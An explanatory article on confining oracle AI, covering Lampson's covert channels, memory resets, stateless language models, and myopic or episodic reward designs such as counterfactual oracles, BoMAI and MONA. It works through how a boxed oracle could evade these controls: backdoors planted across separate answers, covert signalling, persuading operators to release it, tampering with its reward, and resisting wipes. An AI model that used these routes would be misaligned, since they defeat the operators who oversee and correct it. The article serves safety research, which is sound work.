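# Resets, Statelessness and Cross-Checking Several Copies of a Boxed AI

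## Boxed AI and the rule that a confined program must have no memory

A boxed AI is an AI system whose operators let it affect the world only through outputs they permit. The simplest kind is an oracle, which only answers questions. People who study the risks of very capable AI are interested in boxed systems because a machine with harmful goals can do less through a text window than with a bank account and a network connection. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, since the people who read the answers can fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the machine.

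If the box holds, an oracle can do harm only through its answers. It could carry out a plan over many answers. Suppose a company asks it for software, one short routine at a time, over a year. Every routine passes inspection, but once the company has installed them all, together they give the oracle control of a machine outside the box. The oracle could also do harm with a single lie, which doesn't depend on earlier or later answers. For example, the company might ask whether a routine from another supplier contains a security hole, and the oracle might answer no although its own analysis found one.

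Three related proposals address these dangers. Operators can wipe the oracle's memory between questions, so that it keeps no record of which routines it has already supplied. They can reward each answer separately, so that the system gains nothing in training from using one answer to set up another. To guard against a single lie, they can ask several systems that cannot communicate the same question and compare the answers. The main objection to these proposals is that systems that reason alike may act together without communicating.

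The idea of making a program safe by taking away its memory comes from work on the security of shared computers in the early 1970s.

### Lampson's confinement problem

When many people run programs on one machine, someone will eventually want to use a stranger's program on private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this situation with three parties. The customer is a program that holds the data. The service is a program that the customer calls but does not trust. The owner supplies the service and may want the data. For example, a taxpayer might give income figures to a tax-calculating service whose owner would like a list of who earns what.

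Lampson, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, saw two ways in which the service could injure the customer. It could do its job badly, or it could leak the customer's data to the service's owner. He set bad work aside because he saw no general technical cure for it short of certifying the program, and because the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. But that evidence helps only if the customer can tell that the output is wrong. A taxpayer can have the sum done again, but people who consult an oracle because a question is beyond them may be unable to tell that its answer is wrong. The injury Lampson set aside therefore matters in the AI debate, where it takes the form of a lie in a single answer.

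The first item on his list of possible leaks, numbered zero, is memory. A service with memory can collect a customer's data, store it, and hand it over when the service's owner next calls it. It doesn't need to break into anything or send the data anywhere in the meantime.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, by which he meant that nothing it learns during one call may remain inside it when the next call comes. He thought this was easy to enforce on most systems of the time. In his example, a procedure in the programming language ALGOL is memoryless if it has no "own" variables, which keep their values after the procedure ends, and refers to no global variables, which belong to the surrounding program and also outlast the procedure. Anyone can check this by reading the procedure's code, without judging what its author intended. Lampson wanted to confine an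 *arbitrary* program, including one written in bad faith. Much of the rule's appeal for AI is that it doesn't require trusting the goals of the system inside the box.

The rule is not enough by itself, because Lampson's six remaining leaks work even for a service that has no memory. Such a service can write the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, as any useful program must be allowed to do, and let the owner read it before the job ends. It can send a message to a process the owner controls. It can also hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that even a suitably restricted bill would carry a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

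The last two leaks, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, use parts of the system that were not designed for communication. One uses file locks. Many systems prevent a program from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service sends one bit by either opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program reads the bit by checking whether it can open the same file for writing. With two more files as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to confirm that it has arrived, the service can send a stream of any length. The other leak uses the load on the machine. The service varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, and a program running at the same time detects the pattern in the system's performance. This channel is slow and noisy, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the service has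 any effect on performance.

A further rule, *total isolation*, would stop all of this by forbidding a confined program to call any other program. Lampson dismissed the rule as quite impractical because programs constantly call the supervisor, often without any explicit instruction to do so. The supervisor is the part of the system that hands out files, memory and processor time. He relaxed the rule into *transitivity*, which lets a confined program call another program but requires the called program to be confined too if the customer does not trust it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if its designers find and block every channel.

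Lampson sorted the channels into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are those the service needs for its work, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the system load, were never meant to carry information. He thought storage channels were fairly easy to deal with once the designers had found them all. For the other two kinds he proposed *masking*, under which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. Customers can even write their own bills, much as a buyer sends a purchase order, because the vendor can refuse them. Under *enforcement*, the supervisor holds the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or making pointless disk accesses to blur the signal. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks. Lampson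 did not expect any rigorous method for finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

### Forgetting everything, or only what matters

A service with no memory at all can't keep the records it needs to bill its customers. Graham and Peter Denning (1972), in *Protection: Principles and Practice*, had already asked for a narrower restriction. They ranked seven levels of protection by how hard each is to build and put "memoryless subsystems" sixth, just below programs shown in advance to be correct. Their example is the tax service, which may keep billing records about its customers but no secret record of their incomes.

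*Memoryless Subsystems* (Fenton, *Computer Journal*, 1974) gave an early formal model of this. It uses the Data Mark Machine, a very simple abstract computer in which every storage place is marked *priv* for confidential or *null* for everything else. The machine blocks any copying from a priv place to a null one. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives a readable account of the machine.

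That check alone fails, because a program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose the instruction is "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0", where *a* is confidential and *b* is public and starts at 1. Nothing moves from *a* to *b*, yet anyone who looks at *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0. Fenton therefore also marked the program counter, the register that holds the machine's place in the program. When the machine enters a branch that depends on a confidential value, the counter is marked priv, and while it has that mark, the machine blocks every write to a null place. The counter gets its old mark back when the machine leaves the branch. In the example, *b* now stays at 1 whatever *a* was. Fenton proved that if the marks on storage never change, the machine need only check the writes that a program attempts and can ignore the ones it skips.

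The result fails if a storage place can change its mark to match its contents, and Fenton gave a program that demonstrates this. In the program, *b* and *c* both start as false with a null mark, and *a* is confidential.

1. If *a* is false, set *c* to true.
2. If *c* is false, set *b* to true.

When *a* is true, line 1 does nothing, *c* stays false and marked null, and line 2 makes *b* true. When *a* is false, line 1 makes *c* true and marks it priv, line 2 does nothing, and *b* stays false. Either way, *b* ends up equal to *a* but is marked public. Fenton and others found repairs, such as restoring *c*'s old value and mark after line 1, but the example shows how much care it takes to let a program remember only harmless things.

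Denning describes the usual solution to the confinement problem in 1976 as having the program keep no information, confidential or not. Controlling information flow is described as more flexible, but a program that remembers nothing doesn't need it. The AI proposals mostly return to the rule against any memory, because the numbers inside a trained neural network aren't labelled to distinguish a harmless fact from a step in a plan.

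### From leaking data to pursuing a plan

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", taking up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to "leakproof" the arrival of superintelligence. Yampolskiy's essay *The AI containment problem* sets out four of Lampson's rules as "Laws of Confinement": total isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement. It also adds a covert channel in which an AI sends Morse code by speeding up and slowing down a processor fan. The four laws leave out the memoryless rule. Lampson partly encouraged this omission by stating the rule and then taking it for granted in everything that followed.

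Lampson's rule that a confined program must have no memory is the one that matters most for the oracle proposals, but they use it for a different purpose. Lampson wanted to stop data from reaching the program's owner, whereas the oracle proposals are meant to stop the program itself from pursuing a plan. A laboratory that runs its own oracle is both customer and owner, so it has no secrets to keep from itself. It wants to prevent the oracle from carrying progress on a plan from one run to the next. The philosopher Toby Ord's proposal to reset an oracle between questions uses the memoryless rule for this purpose.

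The danger also moves to the program's answer to its caller, a channel that Lampson left open on purpose. He defined confinement as stopping a program from sending information to anyone except its caller, but with an oracle, the caller is the one at risk. Masking cannot close this channel, because a caller who could specify the answer in advance would not need to ask.

Two systems on the same hardware might signal to each other through long-known channels such as file locks or system load, so operators who compare several oracles have to confine each from the others. This is harder if the confined programs can reason about one another. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends Lampson's analysis to that case.

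### Reset, stateless call, episode, copy and variant

Several neighbouring terms describe systems that start afresh or run side by side, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A **reset** returns a system to a fixed earlier state, erasing everything it has stored internally since then. Suppose an oracle adjusts its own parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, as it works. Engineers save an image of everything on its machine on Monday morning and restore that image after each answer, so the oracle receives Tuesday's question in the same state it was in on Monday morning. If they restore the image only at midnight, the oracle can build on its earlier answers throughout the day.

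A system that handles **stateless calls** keeps nothing internally from one call to the next, so there is nothing to restore. Its output depends only on the fixed program, the present input and chance. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer's software has to send the whole conversation with every request. If a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and the software then sends only "and in Fahrenheit?", the model cannot tell what the question is about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as memory-less functions with parameters that stay the same between calls and no global variables with a history. Lampson's remark about ALGOL procedures applies to them almost word for word.

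A product built on a stateless model can still store a lot of information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates three places where such a product can hold it: the model's fixed parameters, the current prompt, and outside stores such as logs and user profiles, from which the product copies material back into the prompt. These stores resemble the file in the owner's directory. If an operator pastes an oracle's old answers into the next question, the oracle can use them as notes even if someone has wiped the machine completely.

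The operator can also choose whether a model is stateless. With message threads, a test feature, Anthropic's service keeps the conversation and deletes it no more than an hour after its last use. The history a stateless model receives may also be false. Anthropic's guide tells developers they may write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and the model has no record of its own to compare them with.

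An **episode** is one bounded run of a system, after which its reward is settled. For a program that learns chess by playing, an episode might be one game, with a reward for winning given after the last move. Episodes determine what counts towards a reward, and a system's memory can last for less or more time than an episode. A coding assistant might make forty stateless calls in one episode, each with the transcript so far as its input, and receive a single grade for the finished program. An oracle with one-question episodes might keep notes across all of them.

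A **copy** is another running instance of the same program with the same learned parameters. When two customers use one model at the same moment, the provider may be running two copies on two servers. Copies can also run at different times. An oracle before a reset and the same oracle after it are much like two copies on separate machines, because the program and parameters are identical and neither run has access to what the other did.

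A **variant** is a system built for the same task with different code, training or information. If the company with the suspect routine commissions a second oracle, trained from scratch on other data, the new oracle is a variant of the first. Running the existing oracle on a second server only creates another copy, and any difference between the two copies' answers to the same question comes from chance.

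## Wiping the memory between questions

Toby Ord proposed resetting the oracle after every answer. When a question builds on earlier work, the operators paste the relevant earlier answers into it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute discuss the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and credit it to Ord.

The shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, treats the reset as one precaution among many. It first recommends limiting what the oracle may say, for instance to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It then lists the reset, ahead of two measures it considers less useful: running the oracle inside nested virtual machines and limiting the information people give it. It claims only that wiping the oracle prevents "certain types of long term plans".

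The argument that a reset makes an oracle safer has three premises:

1. Serious harm takes several answers that fit together.
2. An oracle can make its answers fit together only if it remembers the earlier ones.
3. The oracle cares only about its own continuing run, so it has no reason to help a later run finish what it began.

The argument needs the first premise and at least one of the other two. If the second is true, a wiped oracle can't continue a plan. If the second is false but the third is true, the oracle could use clues to resume the plan but has no motive to do so.

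The first premise fails whenever a single answer can do the damage. The companion paper warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", and a single blueprint could contain one. Resets do more good when the operators also keep answers short, because a one-word reply has much less room for a scheme than a hundred thousand lines of code, which could hold every part of one.

The timing of the reset also matters, because an oracle whose memory is wiped only when a conversation ends could try to talk its operators into releasing it before then. The companion paper recounts five trials in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI against people who stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. He persuaded three of them to let him out.

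### Why forgetting need not end a plan

A reset restores the oracle's goals along with everything else. If its parameters lead it to a certain plan on Monday, it can reach the same plan on Tuesday without remembering it. Similarly, someone who always hides the spare key under the third flowerpot doesn't need to remember hiding it, because they can ask themselves where they would have put it.

This works only for choices that the program makes the same way every time. If the oracle chose part of its plan at random, the reset erases that part. The same limit applies in the word game Hangman, where the host picks a secret word and must answer each guessed letter consistently with it. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a host who sees only the public record can't guarantee both that the record fits more than one word and that every reply fits the word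 first chosen. Suppose the record so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. A host who picked "cat" must fill in the last letter, and a host who picked "car" must say there is no T. The record is the same in both cases, so a host who sees only the record will give the same reply in both, or the same odds of each reply.

To test this on language models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway and ran several continuations from the same point. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the record. A consistent host would say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. Standard chat models failed at every size tested, and so did models with add-on memories that look up earlier material. Models with a private notepad, which the software returned to them at each turn, could keep to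 one word.

This is partly encouraging for Ord's proposal. An oracle can't carry a fresh random choice through a wipe unless the choice shows up in something it is later given. But the proof assumes that the secret can vary while the record stays the same. A host whose parameters always lead it to "cat" would play perfectly without memory, because it could pick the word again at every turn.

The contents of the saved state therefore matter as much as how often the operators restore it. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes restarting AI systems from checkpoints so that information from each task doesn't build up. He also proposes shrinking the checkpoint by having one AI compress another into the smallest system that can still learn ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). A specific plan for acting on the outside world takes a lot of information to represent,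 and a general learner doesn't need it, so compression should tend to remove it.

Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans inside parts the learner needs. He replies that a capable compressor could build new, compact parts to do the same work, and nobody would have to understand the old ones before discarding them. This reply depends on how well the compressor works. Drexler assumes that developers can start from a checkpoint early enough to be harmless, which isn't true of an oracle that already has bad goals when they save its image.

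An oracle can also recover its place in a plan from things outside the box, which a reset doesn't touch. The most obvious are earlier answers that operators paste into new questions. The questions themselves also carry information. An oracle asked to repair a routine can infer that somebody has written it, and the companion paper warns that an oracle can deduce a great deal from any question, including things the questioner didn't know they were giving away. Earlier answers also persist in files, installed programs and finished machines, and in people who have learned from them, made decisions based on them and perhaps come to depend on the oracle for more. If developers later train a new version on data that includes old answers, traces of those answers can enter the saved state itself.

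The third premise concerns the oracle's goal. If the goal is for a certain factory to be built, it doesn't matter which run finishes the job, so each run has a reason to do its part and leave things ready for the next. An oracle lacks that reason only if its goal stops at the end of its own run. The reset doesn't give an oracle such a goal, although rewarding each answer separately is an attempt to train one in. The premise also raises a problem, because an oracle that cares about its own run continuing has a reason to prevent the wipe, and has only that run in which to do it.

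### What the reset does achieve

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom do see benefits in the reset, and one is that it stops an oracle from working on a question after answering it. An oracle built to give the most accurate answer it can might otherwise continue, and try to seize more computers to improve the answer. If the operators wipe it as soon as it replies, nothing still running has that question as its task. The oracle could also try to seize computers before it replies, so the operators have to limit the time and hardware it gets for each question as well.

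A wiped oracle also can't learn about its operators' weaknesses over months of conversation, beyond what each new question reveals. Operators can use resets to hide from it whether a task is a test.

The paper also raises the concern that resetting the oracle could wrong it, if its interests matter morally. An operator who follows Ord's proposal would reset it after every question, perhaps thousands of times a day.

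### Ten design questions

An engineering firm is building a controller for a pumping station and asks an oracle ten questions, one for each part of the software. In question 2, the firm asks for the routine that sends messages from the pumps to the control room, in question 6 for the routine that reads them, and in question 9 for the routine that logs them. The oracle's goal is to leave itself a backdoor, which works only if all three routines use the same secret code number, out of a thousand possible ones.

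The oracle picks 417 at random while answering question 2. Without a reset, it remembers the number and uses it again in answers 6 and 9. If an engineer asks about the strange number in answer 6, the oracle also remembers the excuse it gave for the number in answer 2.

Now suppose the firm resets the oracle after every answer and pastes nothing back. Each run picks its own code. The chance that answer 6 matches answer 2 is one in a thousand, and the chance that answers 6 and 9 both match it is one in a million, so the plan has almost certainly failed. But the legitimate parts of the project are also unlikely to fit together, because the oracle has to write a routine for reading messages without having seen the routine that sends them. A strict reset suits questions that stand alone, but most design questions depend on earlier answers.

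The firm therefore pastes answers 1 to 5 into question 6, as Ord's proposal allows. The oracle can now see the number 417. A run with the same goal can recognise the number as the sort of thing it would have planted, and write the matching code. The backdoor succeeds about as often as it would have without a reset.

As a middle course, the engineers can describe in their own words what the sending routine does and leave out the number, which they see no use for. Drexler similarly suggests that a more relaxed policy could carry forward the products of earlier tasks, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact standard form. Rewriting the material this way removes a code that the oracle chose at random, but it doesn't help if the oracle's parameters always lead it to choose 417. All three runs then coordinate by using the same number, even though no information has passed between them.

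### Language models forget, and products remember for them

Ord's proposal assumes a machine that accumulates state until somebody wipes it, but a stateless language model keeps no state between calls. Even the temporary values it computes while processing a prompt typically disappear when the call ends, according to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026). Two separate calls are therefore already like two questions to an oracle with a reset in between.

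*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that chat products then do the pasting out of the user's sight. But standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns, according to Baldelli and colleagues, who documented the Hangman failure in ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, in Gemini 3 and in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a model is like the oracle at question 6 with the earlier answers pasted in, because it can read its previous answers but not its previous hidden reasoning.

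Developers have been adding memory back because users want assistants that remember them. *PromptPET* (2026) describes stored memory as pervasive across general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, web browsers that act for the user, and general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw. ChatGPT combines earlier conversations with explicitly saved facts to build a changing profile of each user. Some products let users export their stored memory and load it into another company's product, so wiping one system may leave a working copy of its memory elsewhere.

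Programming assistants differ more widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of a number of them. Five, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, keep no memory across sessions, while another five, including Aider, Cline and Gemini CLI, keep some. OpenHands loads project instructions written by people, but the study doesn't count these as memory because the agent never changes them. In Cline, the model itself writes lasting instructions. Designs of this kind store such notes with the project's files and load them into the standing instructions for later sessions.

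Such notes are an unreliable memory. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's software often fetches only the notes that resemble the current request. A question about investments may therefore not bring up the agent's safety rules, and the agent may choose an action without all the relevant notes. These gaps could interrupt a harmful plan stored in the notes, but they could just as easily leave out the instruction that forbids it.

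To get the effect of Ord's reset with a current model, an operator has to empty or control all of these stores, since there is little to wipe in the model itself. Deleting the notes may not be enough. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, showed that a model can carry state between separate calls in its own outputs when people feed those outputs back in, though they do not claim that today's models do this unprompted.

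### Scientist AI and persistent state

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made statelessness part of a design for a safer AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and estimate how probable an answer is, without pursuing goals of its own. They say agency depends on the means to act, intelligence and goal-directedness. They hold that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because an agent has to keep track of its chosen goal to pursue it.

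The Scientist AI would therefore keep no internal memory between queries. Each query would go to a "fresh instance", and identical queries would get identical results. According to the Scientist AI proposal, feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query could turn it into an agent. Users could also make it an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. On this view, the pasting that Ord's proposal permits is itself a risk.

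Goals depend less on persistent state than this suggests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a chess program as an example of a goal-directed system, since it prefers winning to losing. Such a program can choose nearly every move from the current board without remembering earlier moves. Its preference for winning is built into the program and survives any reset, and the board shows how far the game has progressed. Similarly, an oracle's goal could be in its parameters, and its progress could be visible in the question.

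The proposal addresses part of this problem, which is that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from the wording of a query. The suggested safeguards are to leave any mention of the AI out of the query or, where that is impossible, to ask about an imagined world in which the AI is cut off from its surroundings and its answer has no effect. The first is hard to apply because people can't easily tell how much they are giving away, a difficulty the companion paper raised about questions in general.

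The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies less on statelessness. It describes statelessness as a "further mitigation" against strategies that need a lasting state, and leaves the safety of agents built on top of the predictor out of scope.

Their main argument adopts a version of the first premise behind Ord's reset. It covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. To bring about such a harm, the predictor would typically have to underestimate danger on many queries, in ways that fit together and support the same cover story. Having no memory doesn't rule this out, because a fixed program can contain the whole pattern, as with the oracle that always picks 417. The argument is instead that training is very unlikely to produce a program of that kind. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated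 assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

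The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. Its reason for expecting a small *R* is that a long run of matching errors rarely happens by accident. Its argument for a small *C* requires that developers never reward the predictor, or select it over another version, for the effects its answers have on the world.

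## Rewarding each answer on its own

A reset removes an oracle's notes but not its reasons to act, as the backdoor in the pumping-station software showed. Rewarding each answer separately is meant to remove those reasons. The oracle may remember the whole plan, but its reward for answer 6 depends only on answer 6, so it gains nothing by helping answer 9 succeed.

Such an oracle has a myopic objective, which counts only the reward from the current episode. If training produces an oracle with this objective, the third premise behind Ord's reset holds, because the oracle has no reason in one run to finish what it began in another.

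### Why a steep discount is not enough

An obvious way to make a system short-sighted is to discount future rewards. Designers multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.1, a reward ten steps away counts one ten-billionth as much as the same reward now.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom objected in 2012 that a system can have the short-term goal of behaving as if it had a long-term one. It meets that goal immediately and adopts it again at the next step, so over many steps it carries out the long-term plan. Similarly, a clerk who cares only about today could still save the deposit for a house if his wish each day is to act like someone saving for one. Discounting later rewards doesn't prevent this, because the system can still earn an immediate reward for behavior that serves a long-term plan.

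A discount factor above zero also never shrinks a future reward to nothing, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the discounting. Episodic designs replace the gradual decline with a cut-off, after which rewards don't count. The 2012 objection still applies to them, because an AI can be rewarded today for serving a distant goal. Designers therefore have to decide what earns the reward as well as when it arrives.

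### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that at least one answer the oracle could give would lead its readers to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If operators switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer and gave it no reward, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by earning its reward only on answers that nobody reads.

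1. The operators ask for a number that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With some small probability, the system then hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated judge waits for the true number and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

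The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the true number. *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². Its average equals minus the variance of *F*, minus the square of the gap between *o* and the expected value of *F*. The oracle can't change the variance with an answer that nobody reads, so it does best by closing the gap. Its best answer is what it expects *F* to be in a world where its answer stays hidden.

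Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with forecasts for 26 fictional companies. When the forecast is erased, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. When people see the forecast, the company makes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A small neural network, learning only from erased forecasts, brought its error on those to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed well above zero, as it should. For a company that would make 6 if left alone, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do better to predict 10.5, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is also 10.5.

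Users often want a forecast that ignores its own effects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of people who ask about future risks and hope to make the warning false by acting on it.

The safety argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automated judge, and this assumption restricts the questions people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the oracle has reason to answer truthfully only if, after an erasure, someone actually tests the treatment and the judge gets the result. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the original oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the replacement's answer.

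Under Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested letting the oracle assume that all later answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that every answer would then describe a very unlikely world with very frustrated operators. If one answer in a hundred is erased, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million. Rare erasures also slow learning, since at that rate a thousand lessons take a hundred thousand questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

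Another reader asked why an oracle wouldn't give the dangerous answer every time until somebody read it. Armstrong answered that an oracle with an episodic reward has no incentive to influence what happens later. When asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", he replied that designers supply the oracle's reward, so they can make it episodic, and they can also train the oracle episodically if it needs training. But a trained system may learn a goal different from the one its reward describes.

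### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but gives the oracle very few to choose from. In the extreme case, it can answer only "yes" or "no". For more general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could cause an escape and allow only shorter messages.

Suppose the operators give the oracle a list of eleven companies and ask whose shares will do best next week. The oracle names one, the operators act on the answer, and a week later they rank the eleven by performance. The oracle gets a reward of 1 if its choice came first, 0.9 if it came second, and so on down to 0. The episode then ends.

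Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is crucial that an oracle's reward be episodic. An oracle that tried to maximize its total reward over many questions could give a series of short answers, each harmless, that together form a dangerous message. Operators who use several oracles have to settle each one's reward before consulting the next, or the oracles could divide such a message among themselves.

Because people read the answers, this oracle can still make its own predictions come true. For example, naming a share may be enough to raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. Some questions also need a comparison to score the answer. If the oracle picks the most promising of several research projects, the operators can fund its choice and another project chosen at random, then base the reward on how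 much better the oracle's choice turned out.

The design depends on knowing which answers are safe, and shortness is only a rough guide. When the software company asks whether another supplier's routine has a security hole, a false "no" is short but unsafe. An episodic reward gives the oracle a reason to tell the truth only if the company can find the hole by some other means before it assigns the reward.

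### The boxed myopic agent

The boxed myopic AI (BoMAI) that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) keeps its memory and learns from every past episode, and its safety comes from when its rewards stop.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and at each step the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer then sets the reward to 0 for all remaining steps and ends the episode, and the door opens only after that.

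BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then, nothing that happens outside can change its rewards for that episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude that power in the outside world is useless to BoMAI, even if it can work out exactly how to get it.

The paper itself points out a gap in this argument. The rewards are stored in a memory cell on the computer. BoMAI has to learn what its reward is, and it might conclude that its reward is the number the cell finally holds, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both ideas fit all its experience equally well. If BoMAI settled on the wrong one, it would benefit from tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the cell.

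Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use *ℓ* memory cells during an episode starts with a weight proportional to *β* to the power *ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, each extra cell halves the weight. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate the outside world as well as the room, which should take more cells. The models can use unlimited memory between episodes, so they can update their simulation of the outside world then.

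Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers and that every accurate but harmful model uses more memory than the true one. They offer some indirect evidence for the second assumption from a public leaderboard of learning programs. Among programs that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory.

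The theorem doesn't give a date by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before that, there is only an informal argument that BoMAI should find out early that an open door means no more reward, and should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same two limits.

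BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may be wrong in ways the operator can't detect. Cohen and colleagues don't count this as a dangerous failure, because operators who discover a bad answer can learn from it and ask again. That is less reassuring if the operators have already used the bad answer to build something.

### When short-sighted learners acted for later

BoMAI's short-sightedness is written into its algorithm. Most current systems get their habits from training, and small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how training can reintroduce foresight. A learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards at each step:

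| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Each defection gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set *γ* to 0, so only the immediate reward counted. A properly myopic learner should then always defect.

Plain learning methods almost never cooperated. Population-based training often did, especially with large populations. This method trains many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that cooperates can earn more at the next step, so it tends to be among the best when the method chooses which learners to copy. Selection therefore favours learners that act as if they were looking ahead, even though none of them does.

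Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, went wrong without any such selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. The learner tends to repeat its last move, so its estimates are based mostly on cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defecting after defection, which gives −½. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, although defecting earns a higher reward in either row of the table.

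Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments would benefit another learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of the plain methods in most settings, but reached 20% in some runs with few learners and frequent selection. The rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced more accurate predictions but also faster changes in users' interests.

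Developers can be wrong about where an episode ends. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit developers call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. A laboratory might reward its oracle after each answer and think of the answer as the episode. If it trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best total reward for the month, it also creates pressure to do well over the month. Correcting an old reward can also lengthen the incentivized episode. A model might come to care that nobody ever edits the reward, and would then have a reason to seek lasting control over it.

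### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that learns only from immediate results has trouble learning useful groundwork, such as writing good tests before writing a program. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this by having an overseer judge how useful each step will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method makes good use of the mechanism in the 2012 objection. The agent is rewarded now for acting as a long-term plan requires, but the plan has to make sense to the overseer.

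In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase

reward now + all later rewards in the episode.

Under MONA, it adjusts each action to increase

reward now + the overseer's approval now.

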